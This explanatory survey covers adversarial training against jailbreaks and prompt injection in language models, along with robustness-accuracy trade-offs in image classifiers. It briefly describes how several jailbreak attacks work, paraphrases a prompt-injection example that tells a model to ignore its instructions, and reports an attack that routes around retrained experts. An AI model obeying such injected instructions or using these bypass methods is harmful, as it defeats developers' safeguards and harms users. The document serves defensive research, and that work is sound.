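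R2D2, an early adversarial training method for chatbots, searches for attack text despite the computation this takes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HarmBench*, a paper better known for its standard set of jailbreak tests. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests paired with GCG strings. As training continues, it keeps improving the same strings against the current model instead of restarting each search. The training loss makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and a further loss on ordinary conversations helps the model stay useful.

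The continuous method of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues keeps the same basic plan but replaces the attacked text with perturbed embeddings. One version of its loss, as given in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}} \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

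In the first term, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a harmful answer and $\tilde{y}$ is a refusal. The request's embeddings are $e(x)$, and $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most epsilon. The second term is the usual loss on ordinary requests and their answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The developer needs harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, but doesn't need jailbreaks, because PGD finds a new perturbation for each request during training.

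Xhonneux and colleagues tested their approach on five models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. It made the models considerably more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Unlike the attacks used in training, all three produce real text, and AutoDAN and PAIR produce readable prompts.

### Why robustness to perturbed embeddings might carry over to text

The theory in the 2026 paper applies to a simplified transformer that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt. The model embeds each input by multiplying it by a matrix, so an attacker's small change to the input also changes the embedding, by an amount that depends on how much the matrix stretches inputs in that direction. If training has covered embedding changes at least that large, it has also covered the effect of the attack.

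The paper proves an upper limit on the model's error under attack that falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. The limit also depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Very large or very small values raise the limit, so the paper adds a penalty to the training loss when the singular values differ widely. On six real language models and six jailbreak attacks, adding the penalty gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness than continuous training alone.

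The theory assumes an attacker who can change each input by any small amount, but a real attacker has to replace one token with another, which is one of the main difficulties of text. A smaller upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The experiments on real models support using the penalty, but they don't confirm the theory's explanation.

The paper builds on an earlier theoretical result, which shows that attacking very few of the examples inside each training prompt can be enough to make a simplified transformer robust. This suggests that the attacked part of each prompt can be short, but it doesn't show that a developer needs few prompts.

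### Perturbing activations inside the model

A developer can also perturb the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Any jailbreak has to change these to change the answer, so training on perturbed activations might cover attacks that no text search has found. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed one version in *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their method searches for a change in the activations that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse while that change is in place.

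Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this is too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead to harmful answers in many forms, such as code, fiction or another language, but the targeted attack always pushes the model towards the same fixed answer. Their method looks for 64 different changes at once and needs no chosen answer:

1. Start with 64 random directions, and add each one to the activations at layer 10 while the model reads eight harmful requests.
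2. Measure the average change that each direction causes at layer 20.
3. Adjust the directions so that the changes at layer 20 become larger and less alike. Repeat this for ten steps.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones as it did before, with the directions still in place.

To make the changes both large and different, the method maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix with one column for each direction's average change. For two changes of length 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Finding a second way to change the model's behaviour can therefore increase the norm more than repeating the first.

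In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with the random starting directions to 72% after two steps. Some directions led to answers written as code, and others led to role-play, other languages or plain compliance, though nobody had specified these forms in advance.

The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary ones, and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and they retrained the older methods in the same way for comparison. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are averages from an automatic judge of how harmful the answers were, so they aren't attack success rates, and lower is better:

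| Test attack | Undefended | Targeted training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.7 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| FewShot | 18.3 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Multilingual | 15.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

All seven test attacks use written prompts, while the training attacks used none. The researchers also removed any training requests that appeared in the test set. Even so, targeted training cut the average score from 29.4 to 10.2, and target-free training cut it to 4.1. On Llama-3-8B, the averages were 15.7 for the undefended model, 6.6 for targeted training and 4.2 for target-free training. After training, the models also refused more harmless requests.

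CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding problem, shows why the kinds of attack covered in training matter. Targeted training did very little against it on any of the three models tested. Target-free training reduced the score by more than 60% on all three, probably because some of its directions had already produced answers written as code.

### Is it the variety or the number of perturbations?

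Chen and colleagues also compared four kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B: no perturbations, one targeted direction, the 64 most different directions from a set of 512, and all 512. Training on refusals without perturbations reached the lowest training loss, but the model remained much easier to jailbreak. One targeted direction helped somewhat, and the 64 directions worked as well as all 512.

They conclude that the variety of directions matters, not their number. The comparison shows that the extra 448 directions added nothing, but it doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number between 1 and 64 directions. Separating them would take a test with 64 similar directions. The single direction also came from a different method, which could partly explain its weaker result.

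Their compute estimate needs similar care. Ten steps take 20 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately. That is about 0.31 passes for each of the 64 directions, compared with 20 for a targeted attack. But each of the 20 passes processes 64 versions of the input and needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations. The measured time was 0.012 seconds per direction, or about 0.77 seconds for all 64, compared with 0.85 seconds for a single targeted direction. The method therefore produces 64 perturbations in about the time of one, as long as the developer's hardware can process them together.

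Adding a direction to the activations is also a simple change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real jailbreaks probably affect a model in more complicated ways that no set of fixed directions can fully cover.

### A quarter to half of the jailbreaks can be enough

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that 25–50% of their attack samples were enough for effective training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts.

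The RASA method first compares the experts that are active when a jailbreak succeeds with those that are active when the model refuses the same request in plain form. It then trains only the experts that the jailbreak activates more often, about 10–15% of those in each layer. Finally, it trains the router to treat a jailbreak more like the plain request. With OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, each of the three rounds took about 4 minutes of training on four GPUs, plus about 20 minutes on one GPU to find the experts.

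The jailbreaks came from three attacks. FlipAttack scrambles the order of the characters, DeepInception wraps the request in nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as an argument. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the shares of attacked requests that received a harmless response were:

| Attacks used in training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% |
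| DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model got perfect scores only on attacks it had trained on, although the test requests were new. Training on DeepInception alone gave complete protection against DeepInception and none against FlipAttack. A developer who can halve the number of examples of each attack without losing much protection would therefore do better to replace the dropped examples with other kinds of attack.

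Liang and colleagues also tested OLMoE on harmful requests from a separate collection. After training on all three attacks, the model gave harmless responses to 99% of the FlipAttack versions, 97% of the DeepInception versions and 87% of the Persuasion versions. The test used the same three attacks as the training, so the results are evidence of robustness to new requests but not to new attack strategies, although Liang and colleagues describe them as evidence of both.

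Their other tests are better evidence of how the training handles unfamiliar attacks. They designed a GCG-style attack that tried to avoid the retrained experts, and it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 85% before training. The defence therefore transferred well to a different kind of attack, although they tried this on only one model. X-Teaming, which builds up a jailbreak over several turns of conversation and adapts to the answers, was much harder to stop. OLMoE gave harmless responses in only 20% of those tests. Adding multi-turn attacks to the training raised this to 45–55%.

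### A perfect score may not mean a thorough repair

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters, as a developer normally would. The fine-tuned model gave harmless responses to 99–100% of the attacks. When they made it send each jailbreak to the same experts as before training, that share fell to 54–61%. Under the same test, models trained with RASA gave harmless responses to 94–96% of the attacks.

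Much of the ordinary model's improvement had therefore come from sending jailbreaks to experts that already refused them, while the experts that had given harmful answers were still partly unsafe. This helps to explain why the GCG-style attack, which searched for inputs that would reach unsafe experts again, succeeded 60% of the time against the ordinary fine-tuned model. When a small amount of training produces a perfect score, the developer should check whether an attack designed for the new model still succeeds.

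### One example of each jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied an even smaller starting set. In their setup, a developer watches for new jailbreaks after release and responds as soon as one appears. A language model writes many variations of the observed jailbreak, and the developer uses these to update the defence.

The strongest method fine-tuned an input filter on the variations. An input filter is a separate classifier that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the main model. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks similar to those examples, and by a factor of more than 15 on a set that differed from them.

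This shows that developers can update a filter from very few observed attacks. It doesn't show that fine-tuning the chatbot on one example would make it robust, because the chatbot stayed the same. A filter only has to recognise attacks, and developers can replace the filter without affecting how the chatbot answers the requests that get through. The filter also trained on far more than one example of each strategy, and much of its improvement came from variations of the observed attacks.

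### Two older approaches with narrow tests

In 2022, when few defences against prompt injection existed, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen fine-tuned small GPT-3 models to resist it. They published the results in 2025 in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*. They put tags around the user's text and trained the models to treat everything between the tags as material to work on. In one training example, the user's text tells the model to ignore its instructions and print an insult, but the correct response only corrects the grammar of the whole text.

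Before training, attacks meant to replace the model's task succeeded 26% of the time against Ada, 31% against Babbage and 18% against Curie. After training, all three rates were 0%. Attacks meant to make the model reveal its instructions had rarely worked even before training, and Ada's rate stayed at 2.86%.

The test attacks closely resembled the training attacks. They came from an existing tool with five wordings for each of the two goals, combined with 35 tasks and various settings. The test after training also included the new tags, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the training.

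The zeros may also be due to the narrow training, which covered only translation, grammar correction, sentiment and summarising. Sandoval and colleagues point out that a model that could only translate would be hard to hijack, because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction. Training on these four tasks may have had some of the same effect, and the reported results include no measure of general ability. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning does poorly against new attack patterns.

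Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeatedly attacked and retrained a classifier of film reviews. The attacks used triggers, short phrases that change the classifier's answer on almost any text. Putting "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" before negative reviews, for example, made the classifier label most of them positive. After each round of training, the researchers searched for new triggers, added them to randomly chosen training reviews and trained again.

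This raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. Before the attack, the classifier labelled 89% of negative reviews correctly. If that figure stayed about the same after training, the attack success rate fell from roughly 86% to 46%. The training and test triggers came from similar searches and appeared in the same place, yet the attack still worked almost half the time. Repeating the cycle therefore doesn't guarantee results like those of Howe and colleagues, even when the test closely matches the training.

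Arockiaraj and colleagues took the idea from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), which fine-tuned language models on a few examples from test sets designed to expose particular weaknesses. This fixed most errors caused by negation or by misleading word overlap between two sentences, but barely helped with spelling errors. On numerical reasoning, the models improved on the difficult examples but got worse on the original task.

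## Limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training often makes a model worse at its ordinary task. Suzuki and colleagues report that a WideResNet-34-10 classifies 95.37% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with ordinary training and 87.14% with full PGD training, so the error rate almost triples. Researchers disagree about whether a better method could remove this loss entirely. Existing methods can recover more than a third of it without extra data, and some adversarially trained language models have lost almost nothing.

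### One reliable value and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the loss is unavoidable for some data. Each example in that data has one strong value, +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak, noisy values that lean slightly towards the class. Tramèr and Boneh's data are similar, but here a single kind of attack is enough to cause a conflict.

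Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with a shift of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the shift, so a classifier that uses only the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can reverse every shift to −0.03, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because the attack hardly affects that value.

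Compromises between these two classifiers don't work well. If the strong value of an input is right, the attack makes the input look exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong value is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can trust the strong value in at most a fifth of the cases where the two kinds of evidence disagree. Under attack, the evidence disagrees for the 95% of inputs whose strong value is right, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19%. In general, a clean error rate of $\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

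$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong value. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%.

More training data can't remove this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because it would remain even if the distribution were known exactly. But the proof only shows that data with such a trade-off can exist. Photographs may not have it, although Prach and Lampert's experiments on faint image components suggest that ordinary networks do use details that an attack can erase.

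### Are the classes in real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, or about 54 levels out of 255. An attacker with the usual epsilon can change each colour value by at most 8 levels, so no image can be altered to match an altered image from another class. The minimum distance was also more than twice epsilon on MNIST, on the SVHN house numbers and on a subset of ImageNet, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and the ImageNet subset.

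They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. This classifier gives an image the label of the class that contains the nearest possible image. After an attack of 8 levels, a CIFAR-10 image is at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so its label stays the same. This result doesn't apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues because the noise in their weak values has no limit, so the two classes can overlap.

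Building this classifier would require knowing every possible picture of each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets, and new images could lie closer together. Even if none do and a perfectly robust classifier exists, there may be no algorithm that can learn one from a realistic amount of data, as Prach and Lampert prove. A small change in pixel values can also change what a picture appears to show. At 8/255, some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people looked like another animal, and it isn't clear that a good classifier should keep the original label for those.

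Yang and colleagues found that the main problem with current networks is poor generalisation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. An ordinary network reached 100% and 93.81%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Combined with the strongest setting of TRADES that they tried, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. These tests used only 10-step PGD as the attack.

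### When correct extra examples make predictions worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for this poor generalisation in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can increase error on ordinary inputs when data are scarce, even if the learner can represent a perfect rule.

A small version of their example has a learner that predicts a number from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true rule is $4x_1$, and $x_2$ has no effect. The learner always picks the smallest weights that fit its data, and its original data contain no information about either input, so it sets both weights to 0. Now someone adds an example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer, correctly, is 4. The smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2. The weight on $x_1$ has moved closer to the truth, but the weight on $x_2$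 has moved away from it. If $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$ in real inputs, with a variance of 10 instead of 1, the average squared error rises from

$$4^2 \times 1 + 0^2 \times 10 = 16 \quad\text{to}\quad 2^2 \times 1 + 2^2 \times 10 = 44$$

Adversarial training can do the same kind of damage because it makes a network fit many small variations of each training image at the expense of the overall pattern. With enough varied examples, the learner would find both weights and the harm would disappear. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the robust learner fits a staircase. The gap between robust and standard training in error on ordinary inputs shrinks as the amount of training data increases.

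Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean accuracy shrank on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training with very few images sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and that the loss appeared only as they added more. The two findings are compatible if the gap first grows and then shrinks. Min and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens in a simple model when the attack is weak. When the attack is strong enough to change the right answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

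Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images through robust self-training. Compared with standard PGD training, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap between the ordinary and robust networks narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6. These results suggest that part of the loss comes from limited data, but they don't show that more data would remove the rest. A gap remained even for the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

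### TRADES and its one parameter

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The simplest way is to train on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images and adjust the weights. When Yang and colleagues shifted weight from attacked to clean images on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.11%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 39.58%.

TRADES makes better use of the same idea. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by dividing robust error into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The other is the share that it gets right but an attacker can change. The training objective has one term for each:

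$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for a clean image and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attack can move the output from $f_\theta(x)$, whether or not $f_\theta(x)$ is correct. It doesn't use the label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled images. The parameter $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the weight of the second term. When $\beta$ is zero, the method is ordinary training. When $\beta$ is extremely large, training favours a model that gives the same output for every image, because an attack can't change that output.

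Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20-step PGD at about 8/255. The last column below divides the robust accuracy gained since the previous row by the clean accuracy lost:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
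| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

The first gains in robust accuracy reduce clean accuracy less than later ones do. Above a $\beta$ of about 3, this network lost more clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to tell apart, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lost only a quarter of a point of clean accuracy.

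In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES with a $\beta$ of 3 reached 85.55% clean and 46.63% robust accuracy, beating every weighting of the two ordinary losses on both measures. So a poor result on one measure isn't necessarily caused by a good result on the other.

### Other ways to reduce the loss

Perturbation size has a large effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they trained against larger perturbations. On the ImageNet subset, where Yang and colleagues used an epsilon of only 0.005 (about 1.3/255), PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 10.3 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The datasets differ, so epsilon doesn't explain the whole contrast, but a developer shouldn't train against larger changes than the threat model requires. (Raising epsilon gradually during fine-tuning also helps to protect clean accuracy.)

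Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training can make the final network more stable. The usual method keeps a second copy of the parameters and moves it a small way towards the current ones after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau$ at 0.999, the copy reflects roughly the last thousand updates, and keeping it takes almost no extra computation. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports that a related method, which mixes parameters from different points in training, raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.40 to 2.17 points over the best of four baselines on three datasets. The method also left little difference between the best and final versions of the network, a sign that it reduced robust overfitting.

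A developer can instead average the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, but equal weights may preserve the ordinary network's weakness. Suppose there are two classes, and on an attacked image the ordinary network gives the right class a probability of 1% while the robust network gives it 60%. The plain average is 30.5%, so the combined system chooses the wrong class. The robust network needs about 83% of the weight to correct this. The ordinary network's confidence can still help on a clean image. If it gives the right class 99% and the robust network gives it 45%, a split of 85 to 15 in favour of the robust network gives an average of about 53%, which is enough to choose the right class. The weights have to suit many images, and the developer has to test them by attacking the combined system.

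Changing the loss function has brought smaller gains. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new loss with a well-tuned version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 for both. Clean accuracy was 84.50% with the new loss and 84.33% with TRADES, a difference within the variation between runs. AutoAttack accuracy was 55.79% with the new loss and 55.19% with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, the gains were 2.54 points in clean accuracy and 1.12 points in robust accuracy.

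The loss persists in more recent work. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust models had clean accuracies of 82–94% and AutoAttack accuracies of 27–64%, while its ordinary reference model had a clean accuracy of 99.44%. The loss was still substantial when the benchmark compared robust and ordinary models of the same or similar design. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, however, some robust models matched or exceeded the ordinary reference.

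### Fine-tuning with no permitted loss of accuracy

Two fine-tuning methods start from an ordinary network and try to keep what it has already learned. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, aim for as much robustness as possible without any loss of clean accuracy. Their method is intended for uses such as medical diagnosis, where mistakes on ordinary inputs may matter more than deliberate attacks.

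The network trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images for 50 passes, then on clean images alone for 10. The attack makes larger changes to the pixel values that affect the loss most, then cancels the changes to the rest, typically keeping between a third and a half of all the changes. PGD, by contrast, moves nearly every pixel value by a similar amount. The attack weakens over the 50 passes to a quarter of its original strength.

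These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 45.0% | 15.9% | 5.6% |
| TRADES, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 91.4% | 53.5% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Regulated adversary | 93.8% | 64.9% | 31.0% | 10.9% |

The network kept its clean accuracy and became much more robust to very small changes, but it still had little protection against changes of 8/255. Its accuracy on images with ordinary noise also rose from 50.92% to 75.85%.

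The test was probably too weak. Each PGD step was a twentieth of epsilon, so 20 steps could move a pixel value by at most epsilon, and an attack that started on the wrong side of the allowed range couldn't reach the opposite edge. An ordinary network should score close to zero at 8/255, as it does elsewhere in the same paper, but here it scored 5.6%. Hou and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

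The new attack may also have helped less than the training schedule. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with PGD of similar strength, clean accuracy fell by just 0.7 points and robust accuracy at 2/255 by 0.8. That comparison used a fixed attack strength, and clean accuracy was only 91.3% even with the new attack. Much of the benefit probably came from weakening the attacks over time and finishing on clean images.

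### Holding on to the ordinary network's features

ARREST, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, adds two safeguards to the 20 passes of adversarial fine-tuning described earlier. The first keeps the network's internal features for an attacked image close to those that the original network computed for the clean image:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\; h_{\text{ord}}(x)\big)$$

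Here $h_\theta$ gives the features just before the final classification layer, $h_{\text{ord}}$ gives the frozen original network's features, and $d$ measures the angle between the two. This is close to FARE's training objective for CLIP, but adds a loss on the correct label.

The other safeguard monitors the features of clean images during the first 10 passes. If an image's features drift too far from their original values, the network trains on that image with random noise in place of an attack. Training on the clean image itself gave the network no robustness. Suzuki and colleagues think noisy images help because they lie between clean and attacked ones.

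They tested each part on a WideResNet-34-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table also includes two rival methods, LBGAT and S²O. LBGAT guides a network's outputs towards those of an ordinary network. S²O had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the 22 published models in their comparison.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.37% | 0% |
| Full PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
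| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| With the feature constraint | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| With noise replacement | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| With both (ARREST) | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% |

Together, the two safeguards raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.5 points compared with plain fine-tuning. LBGAT and S²O were more robust, so ARREST offers a different balance of clean and robust accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-100, where ARREST had the highest clean accuracy of the leading methods (73.05%) but a lower AutoAttack accuracy than LBGAT (24.32% compared with 26.73%).

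Suzuki and colleagues tested ARREST with AutoAttack, so their results are much stronger evidence than those of Hou and colleagues, though both groups tested only on small images. With the 500,000 extra images from robust self-training, ARREST reached 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the trade-off between the two but does not eliminate it.

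### Refusals and general ability in language models

A chatbot trained to refuse adversarial requests may start refusing harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. To measure it, researchers collect harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many the model refuses before and after training. They also need requests that sound harmless, because a model that refuses only the dangerous-sounding ones is less of a nuisance than one that refuses everything. They must also decide what counts as a refusal, since a model can avoid a question without openly declining it.

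General ability needs separate tests, such as questions on knowledge, mathematics or coding. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Some multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers. The model cannot refuse, so these tests cannot detect over-refusal.

Recent results range from no measurable loss of accuracy to a noticeable one. Among defences against prompt injection, SecPO (2026) left Qwen's average on six ability tests almost unchanged, although an average can hide a drop on one test. LocalAlign (2026) lowered Llama's IFEval score by 6.4 points, but Meta-SecAlign (2025) alone had already lowered it by 5.1. The models and tests differ, so these figures don't show that SecPO preserves accuracy better.

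For jailbreaks, target-free latent training (2026) led to more refusals of harmless requests, even though a third of its training requests were harmless ones that resembled harmful ones. Classifiers such as those of Howe and colleagues seem to lose less accuracy on ordinary inputs, perhaps because they choose between two labels and cannot refuse.

The controls are similar to those for images. A developer can include more harmless look-alikes, give more weight to the loss on ordinary conversations, or penalise changes from the original model's answers to them.

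Defences against prompt injection may make a model ignore legitimate instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual that the user asked it to follow. This is their main drawback, and over-refusal tests do not measure it. A fair test should therefore include such documents.

### Deciding when the more robust model is better

Zhang and colleagues trained two WideResNet-34-10 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10. With a $\beta$ of 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.14%. With a $\beta$ of 6, the figures were 84.92% and 56.61%. The better choice depends on the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, $q$. If $c$ stands for clean accuracy and $r$ for robust accuracy, the two networks make equally many errors when

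$$q = \frac{c_1 - c_6}{(c_1 - c_6) + (r_6 - r_1)} = \frac{3.72}{3.72 + 7.47} \approx 33\%$$

The more robust network makes fewer errors than the network with a $\beta$ of 1 only if attackers have altered more than a third of all inputs. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 95.29%. If its robust accuracy is zero, it makes the fewest errors of the three until attackers alter about 12% of inputs. The network with a $\beta$ of 1 is then best up to 33%.

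Better training methods lower these thresholds. By the same formula, using AutoAttack results, full PGD training beats ordinary training when attackers have altered more than 15.7% of inputs, and ARREST does so above 9.3%. The ordinary model in the comparison should be the best one available. The strongest network of Bartoldson and colleagues beats the network with 95.29% clean accuracy when more than about 2% of inputs are attacked, but the threshold rises to about 7% against a model with the 99.44% clean accuracy of the *VanillaBench* reference.

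Many papers rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) does. This amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked, which would be unusual in practice. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter regular street signs. They also warn that overall accuracy can be high even when results on a rare class are poor, so a developer should compare the models class by class.

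However, the two kinds of error often aren't equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does $k$ times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the robust gain in the formula has to be multiplied by $k$. If $k$ is 100, the threshold between the two TRADES networks falls from 33% to about 0.5%. The share of attacked inputs may also depend on the choice of model, because attackers have more reason to target one that is easy to fool.

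The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests is an attempted jailbreak, and that adversarial training cuts the success rate of these attempts from 50% to 5% but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, the training prevents 450 successful jailbreaks and causes 9,990 unnecessary refusals, or about 22 for each jailbreak prevented. That many refusals may be acceptable if the jailbreaks would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would only produce rude jokes.

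## Checking that the gain in robustness is real

A developer can compare models fairly only if their robust accuracies are real. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and cheap training methods are especially likely to produce models that resist only weak attacks. Six checks, in this order, each prevent a particular false conclusion:

1. Use early stopping, based on robust accuracy on held-out inputs. Otherwise the developer may assume that the last version is the most robust, which robust overfitting often makes untrue. The final score should come from a separate set of inputs, because the best of many versions is partly the luckiest.
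2. Attack the finished model with more steps and more random starting points than the training attack used. Without this, a model that has only learned to resist a short search can pass as robust.
3. Run AutoAttack on an image model. PGD can fail for technical reasons, and the developer may mistake its failure for robustness.
4. Try kinds of attack that training left out. Success against familiar attacks may not extend to others, as when a fine-tuned detector in the PromptSleuth tests missed 85 of 100 altered injections.
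5. Have someone design an attack for the finished model. The failure of existing attacks doesn't mean that the model has no weakness.
6. Measure clean performance on the same saved version. A developer who takes robust accuracy from one version and clean accuracy from another is describing a model that doesn't exist.

### When single-step training collapses

FGSM training is cheap but often gives no protection against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work if the attack starts from a random point in the epsilon box. They called the usual failure catastrophic overfitting. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts:

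| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
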